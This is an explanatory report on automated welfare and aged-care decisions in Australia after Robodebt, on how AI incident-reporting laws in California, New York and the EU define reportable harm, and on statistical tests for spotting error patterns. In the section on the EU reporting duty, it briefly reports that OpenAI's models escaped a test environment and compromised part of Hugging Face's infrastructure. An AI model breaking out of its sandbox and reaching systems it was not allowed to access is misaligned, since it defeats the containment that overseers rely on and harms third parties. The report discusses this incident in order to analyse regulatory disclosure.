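Each company runs its own algorithm, which a lobbyist told Bloomberg Government could produce inconsistent results across states. Because the algorithms differ, CMS can also look for errors by comparing states. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen denials from each of the six states, 2,400 in all, CMS could estimate each state's error rate to within 5 percentage points and detect a gap of about 7 points between any two.

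## Australia after Robodebt: did the new safeguards catch the next errors?

Australia changed several laws after Robodebt so that the next unlawful scheme would come to light sooner. Two later cases show how far this has worked. In the first, a computer kept cancelling unemployment payments after a 2022 law required staff to use their judgment. In the second, which began in November 2025, a computer decides how much home care older people receive, and the assessors who interview them can't change the result. The first ended sooner than Robodebt and the second became public sooner, but neither came to light through the tribunal created after Robodebt.

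### The new safeguards

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several addressed the department's failure to act on hundreds of unpublished decisions in which tribunal members had rejected income averaging. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, under an Act that Parliament passed partly in response.

Kyrou, then president of the old tribunal, described the main changes while the bill was still before Parliament. The new tribunal must publish any decision that its president considers to involve a significant conclusion of law or to have significant implications for government policy. A senior member in each of its eight subject areas must look for systemic issues, meaning faults that recur across many cases, and report them to the president. The president then informs the ministers and agencies concerned, and summarises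 these steps in an annual report to Parliament.

The president can also send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy. The agency must take part, whereas Human Services did not attend Terry Carney's hearing in 2017. Other members, except judges, must consider the panel's ruling in later cases with similar facts. The Act revived the Administrative Review Council, the monitoring body that lost its funding in the budget that introduced Robodebt. The Council can inquire into systemic issues, and the attorney-general must put its reports before Parliament.

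Kyrou believed that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney first ruled against it. A senior member would have alerted the president, who could have sent the next similar case to the panel. He conceded that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling that next case. It later tried something similar with Madeleine Masterton in the Federal Court. But the president could still have warned ministers, and Carney's ruling would almost certainly have met the test for publication.

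All of this depends on people appealing. At Robodebt's rate of one relevant decision for every 700 people who paid, an error that harmed 1,000 people would produce one or two decisions, too few for anyone to see a pattern.

The Royal Commission also recommended changes to the Ombudsman's powers. The Ombudsman Act on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) includes one of them, the power to refer questions to the new tribunal. Another would legally require department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman with an investigation. That would address what happened in 2017, when officials deceived the Ombudsman's investigators. But the duty would apply only after an investigation had begun, so it would not oblige a department that discovers its own error to report it.

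### From "must" to "may"

Australians on unemployment benefits usually have to attend appointments and apply for a minimum number of jobs. Since 2018, rules called the Targeted Compliance Framework have set the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and the computer system, while Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the penalties.

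A person receives a demerit each time they fail to meet a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits, and two interviews to check whether the requirements suit them, they enter the penalty zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, Services Australia cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

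Until April 2022, the law stated that the government "must" impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so staff also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might not deserve to lose a month's income. But nobody updated the computer system, which still cancelled the payment as soon as an employee recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. As a result, nobody considered whether the penalty was appropriate, as the law now required.

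This happened to 964 people before DEWR paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). At 2025 rates, four weeks of the usual payment was between A$1,430 and A$1,670, so the group lost roughly A$1.5 million. Each person lost a little less than the average Robodebt debt, but lost it all at once, from an income already below the poverty line. The cancellations were unlawful because staff had not considered people's circumstances, though some of these people might have lost their payments even if staff had done so.

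The 964 cancellations over 27 months averaged slightly more than one a day nationwide, in a programme with about 700,000 people. The victims also had little reason to suspect an error. Each had missed an obligation without giving an acceptable excuse, and few are likely to have known that Parliament had changed one word of the law.

### Quality checks that could not find the error

DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how much of the process the computer handled, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. DEWR had intended the change only to support existing practice. When Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021, it called a meeting on the subject "critically important", but it raised no further concerns after DEWR told it that nothing would need to change.

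DEWR regularly tested whether the computer followed its business rules, and Services Australia regularly checked whether decisions were consistent with law and policy. But both agencies believed that the law allowed automatic cancellation, so an unlawful cancellation would normally have passed. Checking all 964 cases the same way would not have helped. Someone had to check the cancellations against the legislation itself, as reviewers had checked Medicare Advantage denials against Medicare's own rules.

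Even when DEWR found a fault, it did not always fix it quickly. In April 2020 its IT staff discovered a different error, which kept people in the penalty zone for too long. In July 2023 DEWR's checks found that this error and a related one were causing wrongful penalties. The two errors affected 1,165 people, more than the unlawful cancellations did. The repairs then caused another error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people.

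### Ten months from the warning to the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR on a separate matter. The error had gone undetected for 17 months. The Royal Commission had published its report on Robodebt two months earlier, so DEWR already had a clear lesson in how to respond.

After the lawyers' first warning, DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and the final version in September, after it had paused the cancellations. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations when first warned, but thought the draft gave it enough certainty to act. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, more than 300 people lost their payments after the lawyers' warning, including more than 100 after the draft arrived.

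The Department of Social Services left a critical legal opinion in draft during Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended that Social Services and Services Australia either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The recommendation did not cover the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, whose own draft took six months to finalise.

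DEWR did not publicly announce the pause. Its officials first told the Ombudsman's staff about the cancellations on 27 November 2024, and its secretary informed the Ombudsman on 4 December. Between those dates, DEWR mentioned the cancellations in a routine data release. It stated that a problem had appeared in July 2024 and that it had "immediately stopped" the cancellations, but did not mention the ten months since the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman considered that DEWR should have reported the matter in July.

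The country's main welfare lobby group, ACOSS, separately complained to the Ombudsman that December. It had been warning ministers about the framework since 2018 (ACOSS, 2025). It was also concerned about temporary payment suspensions, which affected nearly 240,000 people every three months. The 964 cancellations were therefore a small part of what critics objected to.

DEWR and its outside lawyers had the first sign of the error, and DEWR's secretary decided to pause the cancellations. The error took almost ten months to detect, less than a fifth of the time it took with Robodebt. DEWR also had much less to lose by stopping, since the cancellations had saved about A$1.5 million, while Robodebt was expected to save billions. The new tribunal's powers played no part because the tribunal opened three months after the pause, and the Ombudsman learned of the error too late to stop it.

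### The return of cancellations

The pause did not cover cancellations under a different section of the law, and the computer cancelled another 45 people's payments that way before DEWR paused those too, on 24 September 2024. By March 2025 DEWR had paused two more kinds of penalty. In a review finished that June, the consultancy Deloitte found the computer system increasingly unstable and could not vouch for the system's decisions.

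The Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations had been contrary to law. A second report followed in December, and in *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

Two of the measures resumed on 26 October 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). It can again suspend the payments of people who refuse work, and cancel the payments of people who are required to reconnect with the service within four weeks and do not. The 45 late cancellations were made under the second measure. DEWR expects that in early 2027 it will resume the measure that affected the 964 people. It told the Ombudsman in 2025 that compensation payments were under way, but it did not begin sending batches of invitations to claim until October 2026.

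The 2022 law also contained a safeguard that might have helped. It required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and human rights in automated services. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt report, it wanted to respond properly and put the draft off so that it would be consistent with rules for the whole government, a delay that helped to leave people without the protection. The Ombudsman thought that DEWR should have issued the rules and revised them later if necessary. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament asked for it.

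### An aged-care tool without an override

The second case concerns Support at Home, the programme that pays for care in older people's own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding, and another assigns a priority that affects how long the person waits. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* explains that there are eight funding levels and that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the rules for choosing between them. The health department objects to calling the tool AI, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* likewise describes it as a rules-based algorithm.

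On 1 November 2025, assessors lost the power to override the result. The government had made that decision before its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. This was less than a year after the Royal Commission had named "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. Officials knew that the change was sensitive. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email with the subject "Dot points on override", marked as highly important and sent 18 days before the launch.

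Critics and the department disagree about whether anyone tested the tool. According to Aged Care Guide, evidence at a Senate hearing showed that the government had never trialled the algorithm before launching it. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. Both claims can be true, because the department had tested the questions but not the final system under the law that made its answers binding. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman observed that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

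Peter Willcocks, a government adviser on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt, Aged Care Guide reports. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the comparison doesn't quite work because an assessor still sits down with each person. That is true, but the assessor's opinion of the result doesn't affect it.

A more important difference is that Robodebt broke the law, while the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Publishing a tribunal's legal rulings can expose a department that is acting unlawfully. It helps much less when the harm comes from following the rules, because the government or Parliament then has to provide the remedy.

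### Complaints and reviews

The department had an early sign of possible problems. In the first five months of the aged care assessment tool, it received 989 requests to review decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about 14 times as many requests a month. The figures come from a Senate hearing and are reported in David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page on an opposition politician's website, which describes the rise as fivefold in half the time. Some of the increase may reflect publicity or confusion about a new system.

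Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 reviews:

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or changed. As with Medicare Advantage, this rate doesn't show how often the tool is wrong overall. If assessors kept up the previous year's pace of about 200,000 assessments, only about 1 per cent of people asked for a review in those five months. Reviewers may also have changed a decision because an assessor had entered a wrong answer, rather than because the algorithm had mishandled correct ones.

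The harm to individuals can be severe. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait assigned by the algorithm, and assessors who quit because they thought the decisions were harmful. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists the tool's flaws among the causes of older people's decline, with long waits, higher prices and the fees people must pay towards their care.

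These causes are hard to separate. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the override was removed. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites a television investigation that found more than 4,800 people had died in 2024–25 while waiting for care. Those deaths also came before the change, so they are evidence of a shortage of care rather than a faulty algorithm. The total harm from the tool is unknown.

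### What the Ombudsman and the Senate committee wanted

The Ombudsman opened an investigation in mid-April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The investigation's scope disappointed critics. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that the office would look into complaints about the system but not directly investigate the algorithm.

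The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and called the tool a "technological black box". According to EconoTimes, the investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or measure how often they were wrong. Independent clinicians could have estimated the error rate by reviewing about 400 randomly selected people, as described for Medicare denials.

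The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee also called in late November for clinicians to be able to override the algorithm. According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), the Senate committee's interim report found that faulty scoring was delaying care and forcing people into hospitals and care homes too early. The committee wanted Parliament to change the law immediately.

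Yesil Science cautions that an override would not repair the algorithm. Michigan's experience supports this, since many of its fraud findings were wrong even when an investigator had taken part. But an override can help detect errors as well as correct them. If assessors had to record each result they rejected, the department could see which kinds of patient the tool was assessing incorrectly. By removing the override, the department gave up a cheap and continuous source of that information.

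### What the government has promised

The government has promised more human review, but not a general override. In June 2026 it changed how staff can correct errors in assessments, a change HelloCare considered inadequate. It expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority is due to report to Parliament in the first half of 2027.

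The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation for an override and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Some people will therefore be able to get a human decision, but the government has not agreed to let assessors reject any result they consider wrong.

Twenty-one members of the federal parliament want the government to go further and signed an open letter calling for human oversight. By June, a joint letter had more than 100 signatures. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a Senate bill to restore the override. The campaign petition claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

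### Faster detection, but still no monitoring body

The table compares the two cases with Robodebt.

| | Robodebt | Payment cancellations | Aged-care tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem began | July 2015 | April 2022 | November 2025 |
| First signal | Already in government files at launch | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | Complaints and review requests, by April 2026 |
| Ombudsman's investigation | January 2017 | February 2025, after the pause | April 2026 |
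| Stopping decision | November 2019 | July 2024 | None by early December 2026 |
| Detection lag | 4 years 4 months | Almost 10 months | At least 8 months so far |

The Ombudsman began investigating the aged-care tool less than six months after its launch, compared with 18 months for Robodebt. The office has also become more critical. In 2017 it left the legality of Robodebt out of its report, but in 2025 it said that two agencies had broken the law. The Ombudsman still cannot make a department follow its recommendations, and the aged-care tool was still running without an override more than a year after its launch.

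Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations covered automated decisions in general. The commission said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear way to seek a review, explanations in plain language, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems for technical faults, bias and unfairness. The wording was weak, because a government can consider a proposal without acting on it.

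In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with either recommendation. The department couldn't have set up a national auditor by itself, but it could have published its algorithm before using it. On 6 October 2026, eleven months after the tool's launch, the department released information about how the tool assigns funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce anyone's result.

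An auditor of this kind could have caught the unlawful cancellations without waiting for a complaint. In April 2022 the auditor would only have needed to compare the new wording of the law with what the computer did when an employee recorded a failure. Auditing the aged-care tool would take more work, because someone would have to decide how much care each person in a sample needed and compare that with what the algorithm gave them.

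## AI incident-reporting laws and databases: which harms count

The kind of auditor that Australia never created would look for errors itself. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have chosen the cheaper method of making the organisations behind an AI system report serious incidents to a regulator. Whether anyone would have to report another failure like Robodebt depends on how each law defines an incident.

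Robodebt probably wasn't AI under the Californian and European definitions, which both require a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. It divided a year's pay by 26, which is a rule that somebody wrote down. Suppose instead that the department had used a learned model to estimate each person's fortnightly income and had produced the same false debts.

### California and New York: one incident, a billion dollars

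California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). These incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a risk involving the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model".

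Robodebt would fail this test because the test requires a "frontier model", and estimating incomes doesn't take one. Even if the department had bought access to one, the duty to report would have fallen on the company that developed the model, which would not have seen the debt letters or the appeals.

The thresholds are a further obstacle. Nobody could say how many suicides the scheme had caused, and the department wrongly took only somewhat more than US$500 million. If unpaid debts count as a loss of property, the total may have passed US$1 billion, since the 2020 settlement, which included cancelled debts, was worth A$1.8 billion.

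Even then, the loss would have to arise from a "single incident". The average Robodebt debt was about US$1,400, so one incident would have had to include about 700,000 debts to reach the threshold. A lawyer could argue that switching on the program was the incident and every debt a consequence of it, but that is a very broad reading of the phrase.

The law also counts only certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon. The category closest to Robodebt covers acts without meaningful human oversight that would be crimes such as theft or extortion if a person committed them, but a wrong calculation like Robodebt's is hard to classify as theft.

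An earlier draft came closer to covering Robodebt. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version that included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Robodebt was a course of conduct, although it would still have failed the draft's requirement of a "dangerous capability". A California State Assembly committee later analysed a version that required more than 50 victims instead of more than 100 and covered only a "single incident". These changes made it easier for a sudden disaster to meet the definition but harder for a gradual one.

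New York followed with the RAISE Act, which, as enacted in December 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Legislators have since amended the act to give it the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the basic steps of computer arithmetic, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

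In New York, members of the public will also be able to report incidents, which is useful when a developer can't see the harm or doesn't want to. But every report must give the date of the incident and explain why it qualifies. Someone with a false debt of $1,400 could supply a date but couldn't explain why the debt qualifies. Someone who had worked out the scale of the whole scheme could give that explanation, but would have no single date to report.

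Legislators wrote both laws with weapons and models that escape human control in mind, so it would be unfair to criticise either for missing welfare errors. But having an AI incident law doesn't ensure that a state will learn about harmful AI in general.

### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act has no minimum number of deaths. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

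- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty to report in Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so a European version of Robodebt, which reclaimed benefits, would qualify. A public authority can be a provider if it has a system built and runs it under its own name, so the duty to report Robodebt would have fallen on the Department of Human Services.

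The provider would have reported the incident to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. During Robodebt, no outside body had both the facts and a legal deadline for acting on them.

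Whether the department would have had to report depends on how regulators read the definition. The European Commission had to publish guidance on this by 2 August 2025, but it released a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets several of the words that would determine whether a case like Robodebt must be reported.

In the phrase "incident or malfunctioning", the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a system "not performing as intended" or falling short of its documented performance. Robodebt did what its designers intended, so on this reading it was neither. But the draft is inconsistent, because its examples of incidents include misclassifications, which could cover a false debt, and recruitment software that excludes people by ethnicity, which might also be working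 as designed.

A single suicide would count as the "death of a person", even if the link is indirect, as long as the death would probably not have happened without the fault. But a department that reviews each death only to check whether staff followed procedure, as Human Services did, is unlikely to conclude that its own letter was the cause.

Another passage may remove this ground for a government department. Two other EU laws, on critical services and cybersecurity, already require some central government bodies to report disruptions. According to the draft, the AI Act requires these bodies to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A suicide after a debt letter doesn't disrupt a public service, so such a department might not have to report it under any of the three laws.

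Robodebt broke the rules for calculating a benefit, which in Europe would be national law. The best argument that it would also breach EU law on fundamental rights is probably that data protection rules require personal data to be accurate. But the Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", and its three examples all resemble discrimination. The Dutch risk model, which used nationality, would fit these examples easily. Robodebt would fit less well because it mostly harmed people with irregular earnings, who aren't a protected group. Equifax's frozen date, which lowered some people's credit scores and raised others', would fit even less well.

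In discussing "serious harm to property", the draft refers to repair costs, purchase prices and whether an object is still usable. It also mentions effects on people's livelihoods, but it doesn't seem to have been written with money taken from a bank account in mind.

The large-scale requirement also makes it harder to achieve one of the Commission's stated aims for the duty, which is to give authorities early warning of "potentially harmful patterns". Under the draft, a provider doesn't have to report a breach of rights until it has itself recognised that the breach is large. An agency that treats 500 complaints as 500 separate disputes never recognises this, so the regulator never receives the reports that would have revealed the pattern.

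Human Services also had strong reasons not to recognise a breach. The scheme was supposed to save billions, and reporting a breach would have meant admitting that the scheme was unlawful. The 15 days would naturally have started with Terry Carney's ruling of 8 March 2017, making the deadline 23 March. The department could have replied that the ruling concerned one person's debt.

### Counting countries, not people

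One clause in the AI Act does count separate cases together. It covers a "widespread infringement", which can be a breach of EU law that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states, with common features such as the same unlawful practice. Providers have only two days to report one.

Robodebt fits the clause quite well, except that the clause requires victims in several countries. A welfare agency normally operates in one country, so it could issue a million false debts without meeting the test, whereas a company that wronged a few hundred people in each of three countries might meet it. The clause has an alternative test, but that also requires victims in several countries. According to the Commission's draft, the breach must also qualify as a serious incident, so the clause shortens the deadline without adding any harm that the main definition leaves out.

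### When the European duty starts

Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, kept this date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For welfare, credit and most other systems that make decisions about people, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 73 probably has no practical effect on these systems.

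A high-risk system already in use on that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A welfare agency that launches a faulty model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for two years and eight months before having to report anything.

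Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A real case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If lawyers can disagree about whether a break-in with a known date, culprit and victim must be reported, an agency can easily persuade itself that a slow rise in disputed debts is not an incident.

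### A database built from allegations

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on voluntary reports. Most are news articles, and editors group reports about the same harm into one incident. By December 2022, two years after its launch, the database held more than 2,000 reports on slightly over 400 incidents, an average of about five per incident.

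The editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call this definition "eventy". They mean that a risk must have led to harm, or nearly done so, not that the harm must have happened all at once. Their queue had filled with reports that failed this test, such as an article showing that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software. They created a category for these called "issues", which are alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected".

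Robodebt satisfies the definition of an incident, since an allegation is enough, there is no threshold for deaths or money, and nobody has to show that the system malfunctioned. But the database could record Robodebt only in retrospect, because it opened to the public in late 2020, months after the government had closed the scheme. Even if it had opened earlier, people would have had little to submit until the press took up the story in December 2016.

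The database's editors could add a similar scheme today as soon as a newspaper reported it. The entry would help researchers and other governments, but it would do less for the victims, because the fault would already be public and the editors can't order an agency to act.

The size of a harm is also hard to see in a list of incidents. A scheme that wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people can take up one entry, as can a single faulty chatbot reply, and a chart of incidents per year would count them equally. McGregor and colleagues proposed a partial solution called a "variant", a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. Each false debt could be recorded as a variant of the first, if somebody reported it. They planned to begin with harmful text from generative models, where examples are easy to collect.

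### The OECD's wider definition

Robodebt fairly clearly meets the definition of an AI incident used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The definition covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A "series of events" can include debts sent out over four years, and "use" includes a system that works as intended but whose design is wrong. The listed harms include harm to a person's health, breaches of human rights or labour rights, and harm to property or communities.

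The OECD has a stricter definition for serious incidents, which requires a harm such as a death, serious harm to health or a serious breach of rights. Like the general definition, it includes a "series of events". The OECD calls anything that could cause harm but has not yet done so a "hazard". Robodebt would have counted as a hazard in 2014, after averaging had failed the department's own test.

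The Commission aims to match the OECD's framework "wherever possible", but the AI Act's definition leaves out "series of events" and "use". National governments could add them in their own laws. The OECD's definitions don't require anyone to report incidents, which may be why its members could agree on such broad ones.

### What else a reporting system has to settle

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2025). A good definition is only part of a reporting system's design. Wei and Heim's paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compares systems along seven dimensions. The right-hand column of the table applies each dimension to Robodebt.

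| Dimension | Choice that might have exposed Robodebt sooner |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Finding repeated errors as well as preventing catastrophes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff, tribunal members and recipients, to a body outside the department |
| Type of incident | Any unlawful debt, however small |
| Whether harm has happened yet | Failed tests count, including the one in 2014 |
| Enforcement | A legal duty, with penalties for hiding legal advice |
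| Anonymity | Protection for employees such as Colleen Taylor, who warned her managers for a year |
| What happens after a report | Published totals, and a regulator that can suspend the system |

The last row is probably the most important for Robodebt, because the warnings went to officials who wanted the scheme to continue. In the other Australian case, nobody realised for 17 months that the computer system was cancelling payments unlawfully, and none of these choices would have helped much until someone compared the system with the statute.

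### The case for narrow triggers

The Commission reads the rights clause narrowly because, it argues, authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that call for no action. If a benefits agency made a million automated decisions a year, got 1 per cent of them wrong and had to report each error, it alone would send the regulator 10,000 reports a year. Ten employees who each assessed five a day would need 200 working days to get through them, which could delay the assessment of more urgent reports, such as one about a model that helped someone make a weapon.

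Catastrophes also deserve priority because they are often irreversible, whereas an agency can refund a false debt. People can already challenge minor errors through complaints, appeals and ombudsmen.

These are good reasons not to require a report for every small error, but they don't justify ignoring the total harm. Existing channels handle one case at a time, and a refund comes too late for someone who has died or lost a home.

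### Adding a trigger for cumulative harm

A better answer is a separate reporting trigger for harm that builds up. An agency or company would count individual errors and file a report only when their number or rate for a given system passed a limit within a set period. In the example above, the regulator would receive one report instead of 10,000.

European law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to report trends in incidents that aren't serious by themselves. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, they must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these incidents if it could significantly change the balance of a device's risks and benefits.

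A reporting threshold needs both a count and a rate. With a limit of 100 wrongful decisions a year, the operator of a system that made 50 million decisions would have to report even if only one in 500,000 was wrong, while a small agency that got 90 out of 300 wrong would not. With a limit of 1 per cent, the small agency would have to report, but the large system could make nearly half a million errors before its operator had to. A sensible rule would require a report when either limit is passed, with the count set high enough to exempt very accurate large systems.

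Tribunal members set aside 141 Robodebt debts in the 21 months from July 2016, or nearly seven a month. If the pace was steady, a rule requiring a report once 50 debts had been set aside within a year would have applied around February 2017, two years and nine months before the minister stopped the practice. Newspapers were already covering the story heavily by then, but a report would have given an official number to a regulator with a deadline.

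In Michigan, judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, so the share rejected on appeal would have exceeded almost any limit. HM Revenue & Customs could have set a limit on phone calls per open case, which jumped a month before the agency stopped suspending more families' child benefit.

An agency could evade the rule by quietly settling cases it is likely to lose, so settled and recalculated cases would have to count too, and someone outside the agency would have to check the count. The rule would still miss errors that nobody has recognised. It would not have counted the 964 Australians who lost their payments unlawfully, because the agencies believed the cancellations were legal.

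Lawmakers would also have to decide which cases to count together, and existing definitions already cover much of this. The EU's definition of a widespread infringement refers to the same unlawful practice by the same operator, and the Incident Database's variants share a cause, a type of harm and a system. If the EU clause replaced "three Member States" with a number of people, and the breach no longer had to qualify as a serious incident first, breaches of rights could trigger reporting once they had affected enough people in total.

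That would require an amendment, but the Commission could take a smaller step without one. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template could include a count and a rate at which providers should alert the regulator. It will be voluntary, so an agency in Human Services' position could leave those thresholds out.

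## Pooling individual reports to find a pattern of harm

A reporting limit, such as 50 overturned debts in a year, is easy to apply but hard to choose. If it is too low, ordinary mistakes will trigger it, and if it is too high, thousands of people may lose money before anyone has to explain why. Statistical tests can be used to set the limit based on how unlikely a run of errors would be if the system were working normally.

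Cases arrive one at a time, which makes repeated testing a problem. If an official runs an ordinary test after every new case, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, she will almost certainly get a false alarm if she continues long enough. A sequential test sets its alarm thresholds to allow for this repeated checking.

### Wald's test on randomly chosen decisions

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gave the standard method, which manufacturers used to check the quality of their goods. Suppose a benefits agency normally gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong and wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 15 per cent. It accepts a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing the rise. Reviewers then check randomly chosen decisions one at a time.

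The agency keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each review, it divides the probability of the result at the harmful rate by its probability at the normal rate, and adds the natural log of that ratio to the score. An error is three times as likely at the harmful rate (0.15 ÷ 0.05), so it adds ln 3, or 1.10. A correct decision is slightly less likely (0.85 ÷ 0.95), so it adds ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11. One error therefore cancels about ten correct decisions. The agency raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.01), or 4.55. It clears the system when the score falls to ln(0.05/0.99), or −2.99, which takes 27 correct decisions in a row from the start.

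| Reviews so far | Errors needed for an alarm | Errors expected at 5% | Errors expected at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | 13 | 5 | 15 |

If the harmful rate holds, the score rises by an average of 0.07 per review (0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11). It ends at 4.55 in 95 per cent of runs and at −2.99 in the other 5 per cent, for an average of 4.18. The test therefore takes about 60 reviews on average (4.18 ÷ 0.07). The true average is somewhat higher, because the score usually goes past the limit instead of landing on it. A test with a fixed number of reviews would need roughly twice as many for the same error rates.

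If the agency reviewed ten decisions a week, it would typically notice the harmful rate within six or seven weeks. A system with the normal rate would pass after about 57 reviews on average, and the agency would then start a new run from zero. Each run would have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the agency could expect one about every 5,700 reviews, or once in 11 years.

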